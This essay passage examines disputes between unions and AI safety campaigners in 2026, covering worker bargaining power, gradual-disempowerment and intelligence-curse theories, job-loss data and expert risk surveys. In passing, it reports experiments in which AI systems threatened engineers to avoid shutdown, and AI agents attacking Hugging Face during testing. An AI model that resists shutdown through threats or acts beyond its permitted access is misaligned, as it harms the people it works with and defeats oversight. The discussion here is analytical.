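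OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also denies abandoning a recent safety commitment, which the researchers feared it might do.

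Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a sensible rule and enforce it mainly against its critics. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information without criticizing anyone. An arbitrator would ask about that under a typical American union contract, which allows dismissal only for just cause. Apart from whatever protection California's whistleblower law gives them, the three had to make their case in public.

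No major union seems to have taken up that case, though it was a natural one for them. Punishment for speaking up is among labor's oldest grievances, and the AFT had resolved in July to defend workers who refuse unsafe AI. The three didn't belong to a union, and the dispute became public less than four weeks before the midterm elections, which may be enough to explain the unions' absence. But they missed an easy opportunity to win friends inside the companies they were trying to restrain.

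Coxon had urged his colleagues to take something close to collective action by calling for different conditions, rather than quietly continuing to work because AI was "happening anyway". The plumbers' president had used the opposite reasoning about data centers, which he said would be built with or without his members. The engineers probably have more bargaining power than the plumbers, because companies would struggle to replace several hundred leading researchers.

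### Unions that didn't move

A few labor texts took up the safety warnings before Weingarten did. The magazine of New York's Public Employees Federation (PEF) carried an article supporting the state's RAISE Act on frontier models while it was still a bill. The article argued that AI could already help people develop dangerous viruses, and that in experiments AI systems had threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. Both are concerns of the safety community. The article doesn't mention that researchers had designed those experiments to provoke bad behavior.

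The AFL-CIO still ranked harm to workers first among AI threats. Its president, Liz Shuler, had also spoken at the September assembly, but *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), in the Swedish labor paper Arbetsvärlden, reported before the midterms that in October she was still calling AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time. The federation's Tech Institute has been publishing a series of policy briefs on AI with the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups. The first was about unemployment insurance and the second about collective bargaining, so after a summer of runaway agents, labor's policy staff were still working on job loss and workers' say in their workplaces.

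Construction unions had the most to lose from a slowdown and didn't come to support one. Mills Rodrigo concludes that the American labor movement as a whole is not leading the opposition to AI, and that local protests against data centers are far more visible. Left-wing magazines shifted more than most unions, judging by Futrelle's advice to be afraid.

It was easier for Weingarten to call for a pause because it would not hurt teachers at work. Her position is still uneven, since she deferred to the AFL-CIO on the data center moratorium but did not wait for the federation before calling for a pause on the models those data centers are meant to train.

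## Safety researchers who start from workers' bargaining power

Almost two years before Weingarten borrowed the safety community's worst case, a few safety researchers had started from labor's worry that employers will stop needing workers, and argued that it could end in catastrophe. In their account, this could happen if companies and governments find they can manage without most people's work, even if nobody loses control of a rogue system.

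### Six steps to disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reason in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing gets done without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
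4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI will chase those rewards more efficiently.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in another. A company that replaces its staff makes more money, for instance, and can spend it on changing the law.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The authors call the result an existential catastrophe because it would be worldwide and permanent, even though every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked.

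The argument depends mostly on its second step. Americans can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because they work. Pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of US output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so people mostly make things for one another. Governments have also needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which pushed them to build schools and widen political rights. Police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbors. A state that got its revenue by taxing AI companies and automated its police would depend much less on its citizens.

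History only partly supports this. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and brutalized them anyway. Workers elsewhere did better because employers needed them and because they were free to refuse work, and a unionist would stress that freedom. Retired people also complicate the argument. No employer needs them, yet rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, largely because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw pensions themselves, and that nobody has yet seen a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

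The outcome could be mild, with people living well on shares or a basic income while AI makes more and more of the decisions. It could also be severe, with AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a catalogue of routes to disaster, includes the severe version. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen "downstream", partly by making sure that people can meet their basic needs, which unions would call a safety net.

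### The intelligence curse

A year before Butterick compared AI to oil, Drago and Laine (2025) based a theory on the same comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. They assume that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those institutions' hold on power.

They expect AI to remove the financial incentive to employ and invest in people. A company that buys laptops still needs analysts to use them, but a manager can give an AI system the analyst's whole task in plain English. If the system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 percent in their example, they expect firms to stop hiring juniors, then lay off the people above them, and eventually the executives. Governments will then get their revenue from AI companies instead of from wages, and schools and benefits that used to pay for themselves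 by making people productive will only cost money.

This resembles the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave most citizens poor. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other countries' budgets to start resembling Norway's or Saudi Arabia's.

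Oil states don't all behave alike, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers built welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt. An organizer would conclude that people with little economic value can still win public services if their rulers are afraid of them.

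Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against AI. The ruler would still have a reason to neglect people and could later take back the concessions, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might make revolt hopeless. The surveillance point matters most, but it is a guess.

### What a cheap substitute does to a wage

Both texts depend on a mechanism that union negotiators know well. For example, if a worker produces 100 a day for her employer and could earn 30 elsewhere, hiring her creates a gain of 70. If the two split it evenly, she earns 65 and the employer keeps 35.

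Now suppose software can do the same job for 40. The employer could make 60 without her, and she could make 30 without the employer, so working together gains them only 10. If they split that evenly, her wage is 35 and the profit rises from 35 to 65. She is as good at her job as before, but the threat of buying the software was enough to lower her wage. Marx thought that employers wanted machines partly as weapons against workers, and here the software serves that purpose before the employer has bought it.

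From here, every drop of 2 in the software's price lowers her wage by 1. If the price falls below 30, no wage suits both sides and the job disappears.

The numbers hold only if the software does the job as well as she does, the employer could switch immediately and for free, and both sides bargain as hard as before. In practice, employers face errors, delays and retraining costs, which strengthen her bargaining position. But the 30 she could earn elsewhere is less secure, because software this good would compete for other jobs too. If her alternative fell to 10, her wage would fall to 25. Matthew Barnett, a researcher whom Drago and Laine quote, guessed there was a one-in-three chance of wages crashing below what people need to live on before 2045.

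New tasks can undo most of the damage. If a new kind of work appeared in which she again produced 100 but software would cost 90, she would earn 62.50, because she could fall back on the 35 from her old job. Software might also help her instead of doing her job. If she could produce 200 with its help, net of the software's cost, while the software alone still produced 100 at a cost of 40, her wage would be 85. New tasks may keep appearing for a long time, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive tasks, including the new ones.

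Formal models from 2026 give more optimistic predictions about pay. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labor's share of US income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and further automation would lower the share again but raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) predicts the same combination if AI replaces labor fairly easily but not too easily, because output would then grow faster than pay. In the first paper's model, though, wages can still fall in some sectors and inequality can grow. That paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labor's share has been remarkably stable for over a century.

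Rising wages wouldn't refute the safety writers' argument. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. So workers could get richer for years while their position weakened. They would also have little reason to organize, since few people strike over their share of national income.

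### Who would be left with power

Tom Davidson, a safety researcher who has studied how small groups might seize power with AI, agrees that wages would disappear. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he points out that somebody will still own the machines. The income would flow to shareholders, who are people, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a world in which every human loses power, even though AI does what its developers intended, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks a problem that develops slowly leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good.

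This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but a cashier who owns no shares would lose her power either way. The outcome Davidson finds likelier is close to the one socialists have long described.

In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors raised a related objection. The author argued that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, people might fail to solve problems that need collective action. Neighboring towns in an arms race, for example, could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still not make peace. The author wasn't certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Unions exist because of a problem of this kind, since a worker who holds out alone for better pay gets replaced.

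*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers more simply that people will keep the vote and can regulate AI. The example of the pensioners suggests that votes give people considerable power. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, and companies to spend their growing profits on politics, so people might keep the vote but have less influence through it.

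Other critics think the theory is too optimistic about the present or too pessimistic about people. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that it assumes institutions already serve people well enough for somebody to notice a drift and correct it, an assumption many on the left would reject.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in such scenarios people stand by while society slides into catastrophe. Workers have resisted in the past, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023. He imagines two hostile blocs, one of people whose living depends on the AI industry and one of people who have lost work or standing to it. Those who lose out may organize better than the machine breakers did because many are highly skilled.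 The construction unions' partnership with OpenAI against data center moratoriums already looks a little like the pro-AI bloc.

He is right that the story needs to include resistance. But he also says that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the wage example suggests that strikes lose most of their force once the software is available. Before the software exists, a strike costs the employer the whole daily profit of 35. Once it is available at 40, the employer can run it during the strike and lose only 5.

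### What each side would do about it

The safety writers agree with labor more on the diagnosis than on the remedies. The table applies four remedies to the wage example, in which the worker initially earns 35 because software could replace her for 40.

| Remedy | Who wants something like it | What she gets | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract that bars replacing her | Unions | A wage of 65 | If rival firms use the software and the product's price halves, her wage is 40 |
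| A tax of 30 whenever software does the job | Kulveit and colleagues; some unions | A wage of 50 | The tax has to rise as software gets cheaper, and firms can move abroad |
| Tools that double what she produces | Drago and Laine | A wage of 85 | Back to 35 once software alone can produce 200 for 40 |
| Half of the firm's profit | Socialists; Drago and Laine, through a public fund | 35 in wages and 32.50 in profit | Whoever controls the payments can stop them |

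Ownership is the only one of the four that pays more as the software improves. If the software's cost falls to 20, she loses her job but gets 30 from other work and 40 from her half of the profit. She still can't threaten to withhold anything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when citizens live on state payments, the state gains leverage over them. One Thousand Means raised the opposite worry about Sanders's plan for public shares, that dividends would make the government dependent on the industry. Citizens could come to depend on the state while the state depends on the industry.

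The safety writers say little about unions. Kulveit and colleagues predict that unions will lose leverage. Their closest recommendation to labor's remedy is to develop tools for "collective cooperation and bargaining", which seems to mean agreements among people in general. They acknowledge that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

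Drago and Laine mention that union pressure could slow replacement, but they propose nothing to strengthen it. This is strange because they want to prolong the years in which employers need people, and the Writers Guild's contract does that for screenwriters.

Drago and Laine want to prevent catastrophes with protective technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to spread cheap AI tools that people own and control, and to make governments less corrupt and more responsive. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Socialists and many safety campaigners would disagree with them about central control. Drago and Laine argue that whoever runs a single national AI project, or a world body that licenses AI models, would end up running the economy. They cite the Soviet Union, where Marxists expected the state to wither away but it gave Stalin his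 power.

That is a serious objection to nationalizing the laboratories. The alternative has drawbacks too, because spreading powerful AI widely is safe only if the defenses are ready first, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that they aren't. There is also less time than Drago and Laine assumed. In April 2025 they expected people to stay useful for at least a few years, partly because METR then estimated that AI's time horizon was doubling every seven months. METR's newer estimate of about 3.6 months roughly halves that time.

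Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which promotes a privacy-preserving approach to AI, so he has a commercial interest in this debate. He discussed the tension between centralized safety and democratization in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). The institute was willing to hear from a critic of the pause even though it was about to call for a ban on superintelligence.

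### Job loss as a route to a ban

In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), published in the journal Philosophy of AI, Sterri and Skjelbred look to workers for the political force to win a ban on dangerous research. They are responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that ordinary safety work may backfire because, if researchers prevent small accidents, the public never gets a warning and never demands a ban. As Sterri and Skjelbred describe the proposal, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

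They find this hard to justify, because people would get hurt for the sake of a ban that might never come. It may also fail, because companies can pass off a small accident as a glitch, and a very large one may come too late. A deceptive system might give no warning at all, behaving well until it was too powerful to stop.

They would rely on mass unemployment instead. Nobody can dismiss millions of lost jobs as a glitch, labor movements can work across borders, and small businesses threatened by AI might join them. Angry workers would demand an international freeze on AI at a level that can't take their jobs, which would incidentally protect everyone from extinction. The job losses would have to come quickly, because slow change lets workers find new jobs, lets governments buy them off, and leaves those who lose out blaming themselves for not retraining.

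So the paper suggests that, in the short run, safety campaigners might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and income support like a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," the authors write. These measures make up much of what unions are asking for, so under this plan safety campaigners would fight the unions' program in order to get the unions' help.

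Events since then have supported the rival theory. The break-ins of 2026 led to Sanders's superintelligence bill, Newsom's shutdown plan and Weingarten's call for a pause, though not yet to a ban. By December, unemployment had not reached the scale the plan needs, and fear of it has not united the unions behind a halt, as the split over the data center moratorium showed. One year in one country can't settle the matter, and a sudden jobs crisis might still unite workers who are now divided.

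Sterri and Skjelbred also consider the objection that a backlash would come too late, after AI had become dangerous. They reply that investors need to see profitable products, so automation should spread before the deadliest models exist. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this reply, because the AI agents carried it out during testing, before anyone had sold them to replace a workforce. The plan also depends on workers rising up when they are weakest, because after losing their jobs to software they have only votes and unrest left. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that unrest could bring authoritarian government or make nuclear war more likely.

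### Workers as a means

The moral objection is that the plan uses workers as a means to somebody else's end. Sterri and Skjelbred grant that the plan is "ethically dubious" but think it is better than exploiting accidents. They argue that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run and firms meet basic requirements such as due notice.

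The defense doesn't fit the plan, because the campaigners aim to freeze AI before most of those long-run benefits arrive, and they oppose the protections that make automation easier to bear. Their motive also differs from a firm's. A firm that automates doesn't need its former workers to suffer, but the campaigners' plan fails if those workers all find better jobs right away.

A defender could say that the workers would be saved from extinction along with everyone else, and that they might agree to the plan if someone explained it to them. But nobody could ask them, because the plan needs one group of safety campaigners to speed up automation while another befriends the unions, and the authors admit that it may defeat itself if the public finds out. Publishing the plan in a journal makes that more likely.

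A safety campaigner could keep the useful part of the idea, which is that many people will fight for their jobs before they will fight against extinction. She would openly support the unions' demands for notice periods and taxes, and ask them to back limits on frontier models in return. She would have less anger to work with, but she wouldn't have to hide anything from the people whose help she wanted.

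## Which disagreements are about facts and which are about values

Safety campaigners and union organizers can support each other's demands without agreeing on which danger is worse. In most of the nine cases since 2023 they did not agree on this, and they formed an alliance in only a few.

| Case | First threat named | Remedy sought | Did safety and labor groups ally? | Result by December 2026 |
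|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood contracts | Studios using AI to cut writers' pay and copy actors | Contract rules on credit, consent and pay | No | Unions won rules in 2023 and extended them in 2026, but got no ban on training |
| Artists' copyright campaigns | Income lost to unpaid copying | Consent, payment, disclosure | Hardly | $1.5 billion from Anthropic; Britain gave up its planned exception |
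| Left-wing writing | Private ownership of AI | Public control or ownership | A few writers sided with safety groups | Magazines disagree about whether AI itself is dangerous |
| California's bills | Safety groups: disasters from frontier models. Unions: software that monitors and dismisses workers | Safety groups: tests, audits, reports. Unions: human review | Unions backed a safety bill and got little help in return | A light safety law in 2025; seven of nine labor bills in 2026 |
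| Federal pre-emption | Loss of state laws, with each side defending its own | Leaving the states free to act | Yes | The Senate removed the moratorium 99 to 1; narrower bills are pending |
| Data center moratorium | Sanders: job loss and loss of control. Construction unions: lost work | Sanders: a halt to building. Construction unions: union labor on the sites | No, and the unions split | The federal bill stalled; many towns voted for limits |
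| Pro-Human AI Declaration | A race to replace people | A ban on the race to superintelligence, off-switches, liability | Yes | Three labor organizations signed; no joint bill has appeared |
| Teachers' union | Harm to children, jobs and democracy, and later extinction | School safeguards, then a pause | Partly | Weingarten called for a pause without a vote of members |
| Safety theories of disempowerment | People losing power once nobody needs their work | Taxes, wider ownership, limits on AI | Only on paper | No campaign and no law |

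People can rank dangers differently because they expect different things to happen, because they care differently about the same events, or because their organizations have different purposes.

### How a ranking flips

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance and would harm all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the two gives a score of 400 million. Suppose also that a lasting loss of bargaining power has a 50 percent chance and would harm 1 billion workers, each 0.3 times as badly as the catastrophe would. The same calculation, weighted for the lesser harm, gives 150 million.

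| What changes | Catastrophe | Loss of bargaining power | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 150 | Catastrophe |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1 percent | 80 | 150 | Bargaining power |
| Harm done to workers counts three times | 400 | 450 | Bargaining power |
| Only what a union can prevent counts (1 percent of the catastrophe, 10 percent of the loss) | 4 | 15 | Bargaining power |

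The chance of a catastrophe is a question of fact, even though nobody can look up the answer. The two dangers rank equally when that chance is just under 1.9 percent, so people who estimate it at 1 percent and people who estimate it at 5 percent will disagree about priorities even if they share every value.

How much extra weight to give workers is a question of value that no survey could settle. But to change the ranking, the extra weight has to apply to harm that employers do to workers rather than to all harm workers suffer. If 3,500 million of the world's 8,000 million people are workers and any harm to them counts three times, the catastrophe's score rises to 750, because it would hit them too. So the ranking flips only for someone who thinks harming people for profit is worse than harming them by accident, as many socialists do. Those who, like Lovely, also blame the race for profit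 for the danger of losing control have no reason to apply the weight to only one of the two harms.

The last row of the table involves no disagreement about the world. A union president could believe that extinction is the worst danger and still spend her members' dues on contracts, because a union has more influence over contracts. That influence can change, though. If the union could remove 4 percent of the catastrophe risk instead of 1 percent, that would score 16, just ahead of the 15. A union's endorsement probably has more influence when Congress is writing a frontier bill than when no such bill exists, which may partly explain why union leaders talked more about runaway AI in 2026 than in 2024.

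Some people would refuse to do this multiplication, and that is also a value judgment. A nurse might think she has a duty to address a harm already happening to her patients that she doesn't have for a possible harm, however large.

### How many jobs AI has cost

The most quoted numbers on AI job cuts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the reasons American employers give for cuts. *AI job cuts near 21,000* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 and for 142,393 in the first 11 months of the year, up 160 percent from the same months of 2025. The total since 2023 is 214,218, or about one American job in 750. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41 percent to 692,510 in the first 11 months of 2026, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

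This count can be too high or too low. An employer that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, while one that quietly stops hiring is never counted. The monthly figures have also varied far more than AI use, reaching a record 38,579 in May and falling to 1,265 in October before the November rebound, while the share of American workplaces using AI rose slowly to 25 percent. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has suggested that companies cut staff to free up money for AI whether or not AI can do the work.

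Goldman Sachs economists made a similar count of 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. They also estimate that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because the layoff figure counts announcements, the construction figure is an estimate, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. The gains and losses also go to different people, since Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology fields, and few graphic designers will retrain as electricians.

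The wider job market shows little damage so far. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October and has been below 5 percent since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but one weak month is little evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

The evidence of harm is strongest for young office workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. That is a relative gap of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers seem to be hiring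 fewer beginners rather than dismissing them, mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Bengio and colleagues cite a British study that also found slower hiring, especially of juniors, at firms highly exposed to AI.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, doubt that AI caused the decline in these jobs. Using monthly unemployment insurance records, they estimated that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates were rising at the time, and once the researchers accounted for them, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Millions of LinkedIn profiles also showed that graduates from 2021 onward were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

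The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. Graduates who haven't been hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues' main measure misses the people Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about most. The LinkedIn evidence covers graduates, but its job records stop in December 2024. The payroll gap kept widening into 2026, well after interest rates had peaked, so it is hard to explain by interest rates alone. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is smaller in national surveys, and that they can't say how much of it AI caused. The fairest reading is that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first office job, but has not yet put large numbers of experienced workers out of work.

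AI layoffs could rise quickly in a recession, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. One in 11 is 9 percent of American workers, or roughly 15 million people, about 70 times the number of cuts that employers have blamed on AI so far. In April, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO was citing a Goldman estimate of 7 percent over ten years. If companies do wait for recessions, low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence against the forecast, because both sides would expect it. People who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find work, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

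None of these studies measures bargaining power, which unions most fear losing. In the wage example from the disempowerment theories, the threat of buying software is enough to lower a worker's pay before she loses her job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found roughly the reverse. Hiring has changed, but base pay mostly hasn't. This is weak evidence against the theory, but pay may also be slow to adjust, because employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut a salary.

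### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Safety campaigners often cite a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers running from 0 to 70 percent. In the invented example, that range would give the catastrophe any score from 0 to 5,600. Researchers in the same field therefore gave answers both above and below 1.9 percent, the probability at which the ranking flips.

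Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey because he thought its questions assumed the point of view of people who expect doom. He has a point, because asking for the probability of extinction produces a number even from people who might never have raised the subject.

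O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* In response to an open question about what one thing worried them most, 3 percent named existential risk, 7 percent job displacement, 9 percent misinformation, 10 percent general misuse and 11 percent malicious use, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). These results are still compatible with the 5 percent median estimate of extinction risk, since someone who sees a 1-in-20 chance of extinction may worry more about fraud or weapons. The survey doesn't give much support to unions' ranking of AI threats either, since few researchers put job loss first.

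*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't show whether the familiarity or the concern came first. Safety researchers can take the result to mean that people worry once they read the arguments, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them.

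The most useful recent forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's odds that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The odds are 2 percent if AI progress through 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Slow progress means AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The 2026 evidence on capabilities makes the slow case look unlikely, at least for mental work.

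These odds, which cover weapons and accidents as well as loss of control, don't settle the ranking, because it also depends on how many people would die. A 10 percent chance of losing 800 million people, roughly the smallest catastrophe the question allows, scores 80 on the invented scale, below the 150 for bargaining power. The same chance of losing everyone would score 800. So the dispute is partly about how bad a catastrophe would get before people stopped it, and the forecasters disagreed about that too. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

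In his own experiment, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. He thinks their answers probably echoed published surveys, so the result doesn't add another expert opinion.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics on the left say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. This argument depends on a chain of factual claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, discusses one version and questions whether talk of extinction increased hype and investment, and whether the increase distracted anyone. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear.

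For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, or how large its impact would be.

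The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where extinction headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. The experiments suggest that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about jobs or bias, but they provide little evidence about the effect of years of such headlines.

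The experiments can't show whether long-term risks distract lawmakers or donors from present ones. A participant could rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, but a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, regulation and the choice of experts. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

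Gavin Newsom's record in California is a rough test of whether warnings about AI catastrophe draw a policymaker's attention away from labor's concerns. In 2026 he heard more of these warnings than ever before, and he still signed seven of the unions' nine bills. One governor who wants union support for a presidential campaign doesn't prove much, but his record doesn't fit a simple trade-off between attention to catastrophe and attention to labor.

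The argument that AI safety distracts from other harms is stronger in other cases. Bengio and colleagues had reasons for leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage out of the second *International AI Safety Report*, but a minister who reads only that report on AI will now learn less about them. The argument would face a larger test if Congress overrode state AI laws in exchange for federal rules on frontier models, because safety groups might accept a deal that leaves workers with less protection.

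People's attention can also move from jobs to catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not kept people mobilized. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organizations that want the public to press for stronger AI rules, so they had a reason to want a usable message. If they are right, safety groups need to campaign on the unions' issues more than unions need to campaign on catastrophe.

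### Disputes that evidence can't settle

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much future generations count. Suppose that both harms in the invented example are permanent and that ten generations of the same size matter equally. The catastrophe then scores 4,000 and the loss of bargaining power 1,500, so the order stays the same. If workers could win their power back after one generation, the scores would be 4,000 and 150, and the catastrophe would rank first even at a 1 percent chance. This is why people who care a great deal about future generations can stay worried about extinction while thinking it very unlikely.

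But extinction differs from other lasting harms because it prevents later generations from existing. Some philosophers think that never being born harms nobody. On that view the catastrophe still scores 400, because it harms only the people alive at the time, while a permanent loss of bargaining power scores 1,500, because it harms ten generations of workers. A unionist could accept the safety community's odds and share its concern for the future, and still rank the loss of bargaining power as the worse threat.

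The 0.3 figure for how bad it is to lose bargaining power combines a prediction about whether displaced workers would go hungry or live comfortably on public payments with a value judgment about how much a comfortable person loses when she can no longer refuse anything to the company that pays her. Butterick would set the figure high even if everyone had plenty. The two dangers rank equally if the figure is 0.8.

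The same question determines whether safe AI owned by a few people would be a good outcome. Suppose a handful of companies own AI systems that do all the work and never disobey, and the companies pay everyone a decent income. Someone who worries only about loss of control would call this a success, since people are still in charge. Most socialists would call it a defeat, because nearly everyone would depend on the owners. Kulveit and colleagues would take a position close to the socialists', so the safety community is also divided on this.

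Evidence bears on how likely AI is to lead to authoritarian rule. The median expert on the Forecasting Research panel estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that rapid AI progress would leave two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies authoritarian by 2040. The median estimate for a mass-casualty catastrophe by 2100 was 10 percent. A socialist could cite both figures to argue that concentrated power is the more pressing danger, and a safety researcher could reply that a country can recover from a dictatorship.

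The two sides also disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Safety researchers tend to give the most weight to people who understand the technology, and Field's findings give them some reason to. Unions start from the principle that the people affected have a right to a say. In the AFL-CIO survey that Shuler presented in April, 95 percent of workers wanted a person rather than a machine to decide on hiring, firing and pay, according to Broadband Breakfast. Some may think only that software makes mistakes, and better software could change their minds. Others probably want a boss they can argue with, however accurate the software is.

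*New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports that workers also trust unions more than either political party to push for AI policies that protect them. The AFL-CIO published that finding about itself, so it needs some discounting. The questions Shuler presented were about the workplace, so the finding also doesn't show that workers want unions to speak for them on extinction. Safety organizations have an even weaker claim to speak for workers on extinction, because most of them have no members.

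### Why some alliances held

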